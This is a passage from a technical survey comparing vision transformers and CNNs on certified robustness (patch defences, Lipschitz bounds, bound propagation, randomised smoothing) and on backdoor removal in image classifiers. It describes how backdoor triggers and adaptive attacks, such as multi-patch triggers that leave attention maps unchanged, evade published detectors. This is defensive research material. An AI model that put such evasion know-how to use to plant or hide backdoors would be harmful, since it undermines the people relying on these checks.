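| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |

ViT-S was more than ten times as fast as the similar-sized ResNet-50 and certified 13.3 percentage points more of the images. It also beat the much larger Wide ResNet. Without smoothing, ViT-S was only 3.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50, so ordinary accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the gap in certification. Salman and colleagues suggest that attention can focus on the visible strip at once, whereas a CNN has to combine information gradually across masked areas.

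The defence is still slow. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified the same 1,024 images in 0.67 seconds. Using only every tenth strip cut ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds but also lowered its certified accuracy to 36.9%.

### Patch defences of 2025 and 2026

Later certified defences depend less on the architecture. PatchCleanser (2022) hides parts of the image with masks large enough to cover any patch of a given size, then applies a second round of masks to check any prediction that the first round changes. It works with any classifier, but the number of mask pairs grows with the square of the number of masks.

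In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a single round of masking in which each possible patch position is covered by at least k masks. They tested it on a ResNet, a ViT and the attention-free ResMLP, and report certified accuracy up to 13.4 points above PatchCleanser's. Their rule for combining the predictions needs independent checking. If the predictions for the masked copies disagree and one class appears exactly k times, the method returns that class. With k = 2 and 50 masks, 48 copies may still show the patch. An attacker might make the model assign the true label to one of these, "wolf" to two and "fox" to 45. Together with the two copies in which the patch is covered, the true label would have three votes and "wolf" exactly two, so the rule as stated would return "wolf". PatchCleanser's second round guards against this, because a further mask would cover the patch and expose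 the disagreement.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness: earlier masking defences certify an input only if the masked copies agree with the unmasked image. If a patch has already changed the answer, the mask that covers it restores the original label and breaks that agreement. The defence may still return the right label, but it can't certify it. MRCert uses up to four masks at a time and different rules for clean and patched inputs. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, Zhou and colleagues report 35.1% adversarial certified accuracy, which measures success on inputs that already carry a patch. The proof uses only the classifier's labels for masked images, so it doesn't depend on attention.

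Defences without a certificate have higher reported accuracy, but their results depend on the attacks used to test them. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's statistics with those of clean images, then randomly transforms the most unusual tokens. With this defence, ViT-B/16 kept 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet against a 40 by 40 patch, compared with 80.5% on clean images without the defence. The paper lists 39% for the smoothed ViT and 62.1% for PatchCleanser against slightly smaller patches. The smoothed ViT's figure is a certified accuracy, and PatchCleanser's appears to be one too. Certified accuracies are lower bounds on accuracy under attack, whereas STRAP-ViT's figure is an upper bound.

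Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran an adaptive attack that kept the patch's statistics within the range of clean tokens and trained the patch to survive the random transformations. Accuracy fell by at most 15% from the clean baseline. They don't report an attack with an attention term, even though they describe patches as hijacking attention. Their results also contain errors. One accuracy is 100.3%, and three sets of results for an attack with several patches are identical to those for a different attack with one patch.

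*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) adds a filter that suppresses corrupted regions. It reports 46.3% accuracy under four simultaneous LaVAN patches, each covering 1% of the image, and 79.8% on clean images. LaVAN dates from 2018, two years before the ViT, so the 46.3% figure doesn't establish robustness to attacks on attention.

### Testing a transformer defence fairly

A fair test of a defence without a certificate needs both a well-tuned general attack and an attention-aware attack that targets the attention scores before softmax. Researchers should first run both on the undefended model. If the attention-aware attack does much worse than the general one there, its settings are probably at fault. They also need to adapt both attacks to the defence, including any filter or token detector. An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

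Tests should place the patch in the centre as well as the corners, at several sizes, and both on and off the token grid. Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack for patches that line up with the grid, which a sticker in a photograph seldom does. If a CNN is used for comparison, the attack should also search for the regions where that CNN is most sensitive. The models should have comparable pre-training, because *Vision Transformers* found that the scale and method of pre-training strongly affected how well ViTs resisted patches made with techniques developed for CNNs.

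For a certified defence, a correct proof matters more than testing against stronger attacks, but attacks can still reveal mistakes. If a patch within the stated limit changes a certified answer, either the proof or its implementation is wrong.

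## Proving robustness for recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks

To prove that a faint change spread over every pixel can't alter a network's answer, certifiers mainly use one of two methods. They limit how fast the network's output changes as its input changes, or they follow the range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Certified patch defences can't remove such a change because they hide only parts of the image. Both methods concern changes to inputs at run time, whereas certificates against poisoning concern limited changes to the training data.

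### From a margin to a safe radius

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Suppose that a classifier gives each class j a score F_j and picks the class y with the highest score. The margin is the lead of that score over the runner-up's. If the scores have constant L in ℓ2 distance, no change to the input smaller than

r = (F_y − max_(j≠y) F_j) / (√2·L)

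can alter the answer. The √2 allows for a change that lowers the winning score and raises the runner-up's at the same time. A margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35 if L is 1, but only 0.035 if L is 10. Once L is known, the certificate needs just one run of the network.

Many papers test small images at a radius of 36/255. Within that radius, an attacker could move one colour value by 36 levels or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a level each. With L = 1, the network needs a margin of 0.2 to guarantee that neither change alters its prediction.

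A large margin does not guarantee robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

### Why convolution suits this method

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid constant for the whole network, but usually one much larger than necessary. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024. Designers therefore tend to limit each layer's constant to 1, which keeps the product at 1 too. The ReLU activation already meets this limit. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which the designer can control during training.

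A convolution is a linear layer with repeated weights. The three-wide filter with weights a, b and c has a Lipschitz constant of at most |a| + |b| + |c| for an input of any length. Practical filters have many channels, but if the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits the layer into one small matrix per frequency. The layer has a constant of at most 1 exactly when every matrix does. Brau and colleagues list nine ways to constrain a convolution.

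Even when the theorem is correct, the software that computes a certificate can make it wrong. The power method, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

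### An attention layer with no global bound

Take self-attention on three tokens, each a single number, with all query, key and value weights equal to 1. The tokens are x, c and −c. The first token's output is

f(x) = (x·e^(x²) + c·e^(cx) − c·e^(−cx)) / (e^(x²) + e^(cx) + e^(−cx))

At x = 0, all three scores are zero, each token has a weight of 1/3, and the output is 0. The slope there is

f′(0) = (1 + c² + c²)/3 = (2c² + 1)/3

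The 1 comes from the change in the first token's own value. Each c² comes from one of the other tokens, because its value and the rate at which its score changes are both proportional to c. The slope is 1 when c = 1 and 67 when c = 10. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no single L bounds the slope for every input. In a convolution, the same slope would be a fixed weight, regardless of the neighbouring values.

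The growth comes from the products of inputs, not from softmax. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* shows that softmax's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2, correcting the figure of 1 in earlier work.

Layer normalisation limits a token with d entries to a length of √d before the learned scale and shift, so attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on normalised tokens. However, Brau and colleagues point out that the gain of layer normalisation itself grows without limit as a token's variance approaches zero. For example, a token with entries m + s and m − s normalises to (1, −1) if s is positive and to (−1, 1) if s is negative, however small s is. Changing s from 0.001 to −0.001 changes each input entry by 0.002 and each output entry by 2, a gain of 1,000. If s is a hundred times smaller, the gain is 100,000. Batch normalisation avoids this at run time because its statistics are fixed.

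Programs usually add a small constant to the variance, which keeps the gain finite. If that constant is 10⁻⁶, the gain can still reach 1,000. Two such layers would multiply L by a million, and a ViT has dozens of them. Ordinary images may never produce tokens with such low variance, but a global bound must cover them.

### Attention with a bound, and networks without attention

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proposed L2 attention in 2021. It scores a pair of tokens by minus the squared distance between query and key, so distant tokens get almost no weight. In the three-token example, the slope at x = 0 becomes

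(1 + 4c²·e^(−c²)) / (1 + 2e^(−c²))

which is 1.42 at c = 1, about 1.00 at c = 10, and never more than about 1.65. But according to Brau and colleagues, the general bound for L2 attention gets worse as the sequence gets longer.

LipsFormer (2023) changes more of the transformer. It scores tokens by scaled cosine similarity, subtracts the mean in normalisation without dividing by the standard deviation, and gives the residual updates adjustable weights. *LipShiFT* notes that the LipsFormer paper reports neither the network's estimated Lipschitz constant nor its robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues think transformers of this kind are better suited to stable training than to certification.

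CertViT (2023) does report certified accuracy. It starts from a pre-trained ViT with L2 attention and alternates between shrinking the weights to lower the Lipschitz constant and recovering accuracy. *LipShiFT* replaces attention with shifts, which have no learned weights and a Lipschitz constant of 1. The table compares both networks with LiResNet, a CNN, using figures from *LipShiFT*. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

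| Network | How it mixes positions | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 75.1% / 33.1% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 73.6% / 65.2% | 44.5% / 35.8% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| LiResNet, 2024 version | Convolution | 87.0% / 78.1% | 62.1% / 50.1% | 48.4% / 37.0% |

LiResNet was trained with extra generated images on every dataset, while LipShiFT was trained with them only on the two CIFAR datasets. These images can't explain much of the gap, since they raised LipShiFT's certified accuracy by only about two points. Model size doesn't explain it either, because a CNN with 2 million parameters reached 60.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly twice that of CertViT, which has 41 million.

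LipShiFT's certified accuracy figures may be too high, because the method multiplies its Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate. Dropout switches off random units during training, but all units are active at run time, so the theorem doesn't justify lowering the bound. In the paper's tests, the highest dropout rate gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy, and the paper attributes the high certified accuracy to the lowered bound. AutoAttack left the CIFAR-10 model with 66.5% accuracy, slightly above the certified 65.2%. This result is consistent with the certificate but can't fix the gap in its proof.

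In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no transformer had been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. The table supports this claim for networks that keep attention. At the same radius, the share of CIFAR-10 that CertViT certified was 45 percentage points lower than the best CNN's. LipShiFT matches some older CNNs, but it doesn't use attention. CertViT is only one method, from 2023, so its result can't show that attention will always do badly.

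The best networks for this purpose may not need convolution either. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove that a filter applied to each channel separately, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. They built a network from shifts and distance-preserving matrices and scaled it to between 1 and 2 billion parameters on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, they report certified accuracy up to 8 points above earlier Lipschitz models. This suggests that CNNs do well because their rule for mixing positions is fixed, as it is in a shift. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains at reduced numerical precision, so its guarantee also depends on the accuracy of that arithmetic.

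Attention layers with a bounded Lipschitz constant can still represent a broad class of functions. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* describes a layer that subtracts a small multiple η of an attention average from each token. The layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to the query is 1 if η is at most 2 divided by the largest squared length of a transformed token, so a length of 10 limits η to 0.02. The paper proves that networks made of these layers can approximate every function in a broad class with the same kind of bound, provided the tokens stay within a bounded set. The constant for changes to the other tokens is separate and need not be 1, which matters because an attacker who alters a whole image changes all the tokens at once.

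### Following ranges through a recurrent network

Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and calculates, for each layer, a range that contains every possible output. The certificate holds if the correct class's score stays above every other class's in the worst case. Plain intervals don't record how values are related, so if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range from −2 to 2, although it is always zero. A zonotope avoids this by representing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms. It handles linear layers exactly. For a nonlinear function such as tanh, the certifier encloses the curve between two parallel lines and adds an error term for the gap.

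In a recurrent network, this happens again at every word, and errors from earlier steps carry over into later ones. Suppose each step adds 0.01 of error and the recurrence multiplies earlier error by 0.9. After 50 steps, the total error is about 0.1, but with a factor of 1.1 it would be about 11.6. An LSTM is harder still because its gates multiply values that both depend on the input, so the certifier has to enclose a curved surface between two planes.

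Zhang and colleagues used RNN-Guard to certify small LSTMs and GRUs against changes to every word's vector at once. Letting all the words vary widens the range of inputs to each nonlinear function, and straight lines approximate a curve less closely over a wider range. RNN-Guard therefore intersects the zonotope with a box. For an LSTM with 32 hidden units on film reviews, this raised certified accuracy from 6.80% to 14.81%. A similar GRU gained less than half a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the LSTM's larger number of nonlinear functions.

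Training the network for certification made a much larger difference. When every number in a word's vector could change by 0.03, the share of reviews on which the LSTM was certified robust was 0.41% after ordinary training, 0.65% after adversarial training with PGD, and 65.29% after training with RNN-Guard. Clean accuracy fell only from 75.24% to 73.94%. But each pass through the training data took 3,487 seconds instead of 9.4, even for this tiny network.

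The certified figures need independent checking, because an adaptive attack on the same LSTM, apparently at the same limit, reduced its accuracy to 56.80%, below the certified minimum of 65.29%. Either the two tests used different limits or data, or the attack or the certifier contains an error.

### Products and softmax

Zhang and colleagues expected their method to be extremely hard to extend to transformers, mainly because of the number of parameters. Attention also creates problems unrelated to size. If a token x lies between −1 and 1, its score with itself, x², lies between 0 and 1, but a certifier that treats the query and key as unrelated gets a range from −1 to 1. Bounding each softmax weight separately then allows impossible combinations. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, either token's weight can be as high as 0.88, but both can't be, because the weights sum to 1.

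Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the query-key product is harder to handle than the softmax. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can efficiently find the exact worst case for one attention head, including its softmax. If the query can also vary, with each coordinate in its own range, the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This doesn't set transformers apart from CNNs, because exact verification of ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note.

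Ataei observes that existing certifiers for attention do not guarantee how close their bounds are to the true worst case, so a weak certificate could mean either a fragile model or a poor method. His certificate for a single head limits the error to a multiple of the squared perturbation size, so halving the perturbation cuts that limit to a quarter. On GPT-2 small, it was tighter than two standard methods of linear bound propagation on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Part of the apparent weakness of transformers therefore comes from the certifiers. His tests changed the normalised tokens that enter one head, so they cover neither layer normalisation nor a complete model.

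### Certificates for substituted words

RNN-Guard covers small changes to a word's vector, but text attacks usually replace the word itself. A synonym's vector may lie well outside the certified range. If each of ten words has eight permitted substitutes, there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions of the text.

Jia and colleagues certified CNNs and LSTMs against word substitutions in 2019. They put the vectors of all the permitted words at a position inside a box and propagated the box through the network. The box is convenient, but it also contains many points that correspond to no word, which loosens the certificate. Shi and colleagues published linear bounds for transformers in 2020.

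For a single attention head, Ataei shows that the box is unnecessary. Let s_j be the score of word j, and let h_j be its value measured in the direction of interest. The head's output in that direction is at least t exactly when

Σ_j e^(s_j)·(h_j − t) ≥ 0

If the query word is fixed, each term depends on only one word. The certifier can pick the worst substitute at each position separately, without trying billions of combinations, and then repeat the calculation for each possible query word. After the first layer, a token is a mixture of several words and no longer comes from a short list, so the exact method doesn't extend directly to later layers.

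The Lipschitz method also works on text, given a suitable distance. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance by counting edits to the tokens. One run of the network gives the number of edits that can't change the answer.

### Randomised smoothing and its cost

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, needs no bound on any layer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the two leading classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under it, the certified ℓ2 radius is

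r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The formula is the same for a CNN, an LSTM or a transformer. More noise can certify a larger radius, but it also makes the input harder to classify.

The defender can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If we accept a 0.1% chance of error and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises only to 1.9. That is about 55% more radius for a hundred times the computing, which is hard to justify for a large transformer. Text poses a further problem because Gaussian noise can't be added to words, only to their vectors.

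Certified accuracy can differ between networks even when the formula is the same, because some networks classify altered copies of an input more accurately than others. In their patch experiments, Salman and colleagues used masks instead of noise and certified more images with a small ViT than with a ResNet of similar size. A transformer may even be the better choice for this kind of certificate.

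The noise also has to be added in the right place. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts PixelDP, an older defence that can add noise inside the network, from CNNs to ViTs. Noise added after an attention block left accuracy unchanged at every noise level and certified nothing, because the network had adapted to it during training. Noise added after the patch embedding behaved as the theory predicts. The patch embedding is a linear map, so unlike attention it has a Lipschitz constant, which the defender can use to calculate how much noise a given change to the image requires. With Gaussian noise, accuracy fell gradually as the noise increased, but Laplace noise could reduce it to chance even at the lowest level.

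## Removing backdoors from image classifiers

A robustness certificate covers only changes within a stated distance of an input, and a backdoor trigger such as a white square can change the image by much more than that. To find a backdoor, defenders look for traces of the attack in the model, the training data or the model's reactions to altered images. Researchers developed the standard methods on CNNs. Some need a CNN's channels or stored statistics, which a ViT lacks or arranges differently, while others should work on any network the defender can train.

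### What the standard CNN defences rely on

Fine-pruning (2018) runs clean images through the network and removes the channels in the last convolutional layer that respond least to them. It assumes that only the trigger activates these channels. Brief training on clean images then restores accuracy lost to the pruning.

The assumption doesn't always hold, even in a CNN. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, tested fine-pruning on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Fine-pruning cut the success rate of Blended, an attack that mixes a fixed picture into the whole image, from 99.52% to 0.88%. The success rate of BadNets, which uses a small visible patch, fell only from 100% to 56.75%.

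Channel-wise Lipschitz tests look for channels that react too strongly. A trigger has to override everything else in the image, so the channels that detect it tend to have a large gain. The defender calculates an upper bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant, then removes any channel whose bound is far above the average for its layer. The test needs only the weights, so the defender can run it without any images.

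The channel averages that batch normalisation stores can also help a defender find a backdoor, because they are computed from training data that includes the poisoned images. Suppose the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, and a channel averages 0.2 on clean images and 5.2 on triggered ones. The stored average is then 0.7. A defender who runs some clean images through the network gets 0.2, and the mismatch suggests that the channel responds to the trigger.

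Neural Cleanse, from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class t, it searches for a mask m, which selects pixels, and a pattern Δ to put there. It minimises

L(F((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x, where F is the network, L is the loss and λ sets the penalty for a larger mask. If most classes need a mask of about 100 pixels and one needs only nine, that class is probably the attacker's target. The defender can then add the reconstructed trigger to correctly labelled images and retrain. The search assumes that the trigger is small and the same for every image. It makes no assumption about convolution, since it needs only gradients.

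An even simpler defence is fine-tuning, in which the defender continues training the network on trusted images in the hope that it forgets the trigger. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) strengthens this by fine-tuning one copy of the model and using it as a teacher for another. The "attention" in its name refers to maps of where a CNN's activations are large, not to self-attention. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, NAD cut average attack success over five attacks from 96.18% to 1.42%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.22% to 64.79%.

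### What a ViT lacks

A standard ViT has no such averages, because layer normalisation stores no statistics of the training set. A defender who has the poisoned training set could still run it through the ViT and average the activations, but a downloaded model doesn't include these averages.

The channel-wise test has a related problem. A convolutional channel's gain is determined by its filter and stored normalisation scale, which are fixed after training. In a ViT, an attention layer's gain depends on the input, and many components write to the same coordinates of the residual stream. A defender can compute gains for individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, but those layers are only part of the network.

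Pruning depends on a few neurons responding only to the trigger. Little in the residual stream keeps a feature in one coordinate, because every component reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotate the stream's coordinates by multiplying each writing matrix by the rotation and each reading matrix by its inverse, the two cancel and the network gives the same answers, ignoring layer normalisation's separate treatment of coordinates. But a feature that occupied one coordinate may now be spread over hundreds.

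The same rotation would change a CNN's answers, because ReLU acts on each channel separately and so gives individual channels a special role. Neurons inside a ViT's feed-forward layers have that role too, so pruning them is still reasonable, but no such nonlinear function acts on the residual stream itself.

For example, if a trigger adds (4, 4, 4, 4) to a residual stream with four coordinates, its signal has strength 8 along the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Deleting one coordinate leaves (0, 4, 4, 4), which still has strength 6 along that direction. The deletion also damages every clean feature that uses that coordinate. ViT-B has 768 coordinates, so deleting one would remove about 0.13% of a signal spread evenly over them.

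### The same defences on CNNs and ViTs

BackdoorBench, a public benchmark that compares defences under standard settings, includes both CNNs and ViTs. Karayalçin and colleagues cite its CIFAR-100 leaderboard as their evidence for claiming that CNN defences transfer poorly to ViTs. They give no figures for individual defences, so the citation supports the claim that these defences work less well on ViTs but doesn't show how much less. Abad and colleagues note that the benchmark evaluates only 12 methods and a limited range of attackers.

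Some attacks also work poorly on ViTs, which can make a defence look better than it is. Karayalçin and colleagues excluded a low-frequency attack because its success rate was below 5% on every ViT available from BackdoorBench. Some of the other attacks had success rates of only about 40 to 70% with 1% of the data poisoned.

When an attack does succeed in planting a backdoor, ViTs are no safer than CNNs. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* gave all its networks the same kind of pre-training, on a large version of ImageNet, before poisoning them. The BadNets attack then succeeded on 96.5 to 98.5% of images with the ViT and 94.3 to 97.2% with ResNet-18, depending on the dataset.

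Abad and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with more than 3,000 experiments on 15 defences and five attacks. They used ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, and poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the training data. They also ran each defence without an attack.

On CIFAR-100, many of the defences worked worst on ViT-B/16. Trap and Replace, one of these defences, lures the backdoor into a part of the network that the defender then replaces. It cut attack success to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on ViT-B/16. Abad and colleagues take this gap as a sign that the method is tuned for CNNs, but its results were unstable on the other CNNs too. On MNIST, many defences kept clean accuracy high on all three CNNs but reduced it substantially on the ViT.

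On ImageNet, most defences failed on every architecture, either leaving the backdoor active or reducing clean accuracy to almost nothing. The exception was Metasift, which tries to select a clean subset of the data before the main training. It kept attack success at or below 1%, with clean accuracy of roughly 66 to 80%. ViT-B/16 was the most usable network with this defence.

Metasift doesn't edit the trained network's layers, which may help explain why it carried over between architectures. But it did not carry over between datasets, and its average clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 12.6% even with no attack. The ranking of networks on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

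The success of trigger reconstruction depended more on the attack than on the architecture. Abad and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models. The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several architectures but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18.

Another signal used by CNN defences depends heavily on the number of classes. In a backdoored CNN, PGD attacks on clean images often push them into the backdoor's target class, which reveals the target. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this on ViTs with 10% Blended poisoning. On CIFAR-10, 623 of 3,200 perturbed images landed in the target class, but on CIFAR-100 only seven did. Someone comparing a ten-class CNN with a 100-class ViT could therefore wrongly attribute this difference to the architecture.

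### How much tuning could explain

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default hyperparameters, which they concede probably made several defences look worse than they are. Most of those defaults came from experiments, usually on small datasets and CNNs. Retraining is especially sensitive to hyperparameters, as the early failures of adversarial training on ViTs showed.

The pattern of failures partly supports this explanation. When a defence removes a ViT's clean accuracy along with its backdoor, a lower learning rate or shorter training might help. When the backdoor survives, the defence might need stronger settings, or the method might rely on something that the ViT doesn't have, and we can't tell which from the published averages.

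Default settings also failed when only the dataset changed. The defences I-BAU (which adjusts a trained model's weights), NAD and Reback all severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, whichever network they ran on. Abad and colleagues measured a defence's sensitivity to the dataset by averaging how far the attack success rate on each dataset lay from the mean over all datasets. For example, rates of 10%, 20% and 60% have a mean of 30% and an average deviation of 20 points.

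Most defences varied widely on this measure. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored close to zero, and none of them was usable on ImageNet, where the first two reduced clean accuracy to about zero and PDB failed completely. A low score can therefore mean that a defence consistently breaks the model.

Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times on ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them, so a small gap between two architectures in a single run could be due to chance. Poor tuning probably explains part of the ViT's weakness, but measuring how much would require searching equally thoroughly for good settings on each network and repeating the runs.

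### Dropping and shuffling patches

The detector in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* uses two random alterations. PatchDrop removes some squares of the image, and PatchShuffle rearranges the squares.

A ViT often still recognises a clean photograph when many of its patches are removed. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, clean accuracy fell only slightly with almost half of each image missing. A trigger confined to one patch is more easily disrupted, so dropping patches (PatchDrop) often changes the predicted label. If the trigger is blended into the whole image, shuffling the patches destroys the object's shape but leaves pieces of the trigger in every patch, so the model keeps predicting the attacker's class.

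The detector applies both alterations to each image T times and counts the label changes, F_d for dropping and F_s for shuffling. It flags the image if

F_d > k_d or F_s < k_s

The defender sets k_d at the 90th percentile of the counts for clean images and k_s at the 10th. Suppose T is 20, k_d is 3 and k_s is 8. An image whose label changes 12 times under dropping is suspicious, and so is one whose label changes only twice under shuffling.

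Each cell in the table gives the percentage of triggered images flagged, then the percentage of clean images flagged by mistake. ReFool uses a faint reflection as its trigger, and BiT is a large pre-trained CNN.

| Attack | Dataset | ViT | ResNet-18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 90.1 / 0.5 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 90.0 / 12.3 |
| BadNets | GTSRB | 94.9 / 1.2 | 93.8 / 10.0 | 93.9 / 7.1 |
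| BadNets | Tiny ImageNet | 95.8 / 35.3 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.6 / 57.4 |
| ReFool | CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 16.8 | 48.9 / 10.7 | 79.1 / 33.1 |
| ReFool | GTSRB | 84.1 / 4.4 | 80.2 / 3.4 | 83.3 / 7.9 |
| ReFool | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9 / 12.3 | 12.0 / 4.0 | 5.1 / 1.1 |

Against BadNets, the detector finds about as many triggered images on the CNNs as on the ViT, but it raises more false alarms on the CNNs. The ViT has a much larger advantage against ReFool, especially on Tiny ImageNet. BiT is also large and pre-trained, so size and pre-training alone are unlikely to explain the gap. False alarms are a practical problem on the ViT too. The paper reports a rate below 3%, but its Tiny ImageNet results show that the detector flagged 35% of clean images in the BadNets test.

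The method can also clean a training set. The defender trains a model for 50 epochs, uses it to remove suspicious images and trains again. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, this cut attack success on the ViT to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes, without reducing clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, attack success fell to 15.8%, but clean accuracy dropped by about 4.5 points because the filter also removed many good images.

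### Blocking the region that draws attention

The heatmap defence in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* combines attention weights with gradients to find the most influential region of an image, then covers it with a black square. In the tests, the trigger and the square were each 30 by 30 pixels, about 1.8% of a 224 by 224 image. A defender therefore needs to know roughly how large the trigger is.

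Against a clean-label attack on ImageNet, blocking cut attack success on ViT-Base from 61.4% to 16.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 79.0% to 76.9%. On ResNet-50, attack success rose slightly, from 34.8% to 37.2%, and clean accuracy fell by about ten points. The CNN's heatmap missed the trigger and often covered a useful part of the image.

This is weaker evidence about architecture than it appears, because the two networks' heatmaps came from different methods. The CNN heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and Full-Gradient, which don't use attention weights. A better heatmap might show the trigger in a CNN as well.

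A trigger spread over the whole image defeats the method because a square covering 2% of the image leaves 98% of the trigger in place. Karayalçin and colleagues make the same criticism of patch processing, but that detector doesn't use attention weights, and its published results against ReFool were good.

### Re-tests and adaptive attacks

In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) re-tested both defences on four datasets and got much worse results for patch processing. On average across all the attacks, the detector flagged 10.34% of triggered images and 9.79% of clean ones, which is little better than flagging a tenth of all images at random.

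The two sets of results differ even for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where the original paper reports 90.1% detection and the re-test only 3.4%. Differences in the trigger, the training or the thresholds might explain the gap. Liu and colleagues had a reason to want the defence to fail, because they were presenting a new attack, and the detector's inventors had a reason to want it to succeed. An independent replication would therefore be valuable. Detection rates in the re-test were also low against WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image. They ranged from 0.2 to 4.4%, which supports the criticism by Karayalçin and colleagues.

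Attention blocking worked better against simple patches. With it, BadNets had a success rate between 1.6% and 33.6%, depending on the dataset. But it hardly affected TrojViT and DBIA, two attacks designed for ViTs, which still succeeded at least 94.8% of the time.

Later attacks are designed to evade these defences. Karayalçin and colleagues cite two that aim to evade attention-based detectors, and Liu and colleagues designed theirs to leave attention maps almost unchanged. Blocking covers only the single strongest region, so it can work only if the image contains a single trigger. When Liu and colleagues put the trigger in one fixed patch, their attack still succeeded 55.6 to 96.5% of the time after blocking. With copies in ten patches, it succeeded practically 100% of the time, and the patch-processing detector flagged no more than 4% of the images.

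Liu and colleagues also found that a trigger learned in one patch of a ViT often works in neighbouring patches, whereas a CNN was more sensitive to the trigger's position. They attribute this to self-attention, but they compared a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet with a CNN with three convolutional layers trained on CIFAR-10, so the difference could also come from model size, pre-training or image resolution. The ViT result matters more for defenders, because they can't assume a trigger will stay where the attacker put it during training.

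### Removing a backdoor as a direction

Karayalçin and colleagues looked for the backdoor in the residual stream without assuming that it occupies particular neurons. They took pairs of images that differ only in the trigger, x without it and x_t with it. At each layer l, they calculated the average difference in activations:

r^l = (1/N) Σ (x_t^l − x^l)

where N is the number of pairs. Both images in a pair show the same scene, so much of the ordinary content cancels and the average mainly represents the trigger.

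Adding this direction to the activations of clean images tests whether it causes the backdoor behaviour. Adding it to all the tokens moved 93.7% of clean images to the attacker's class on average, while adding it to only the [CLS] token moved 67.6%. Subtracting it from all the tokens of triggered images restored the correct label in 53.8% of cases.

They then removed the direction permanently by editing the weights. For each model, they chose the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer, and scaled its direction to length 1. With that vector written as r, the edit is

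W_new = W − rrᵀW

The last term is the part of the matrix's output along r. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and the original matrix writes (5, 5) to the stream. The part along r has size 0.6·5 + 0.8·5 = 7, so the edit subtracts 7·(0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to r. Karayalçin and colleagues applied the edit to the embedding layer and to the output matrices of every attention and feed-forward layer, so none of them could write to the stream along the trigger's direction any more.

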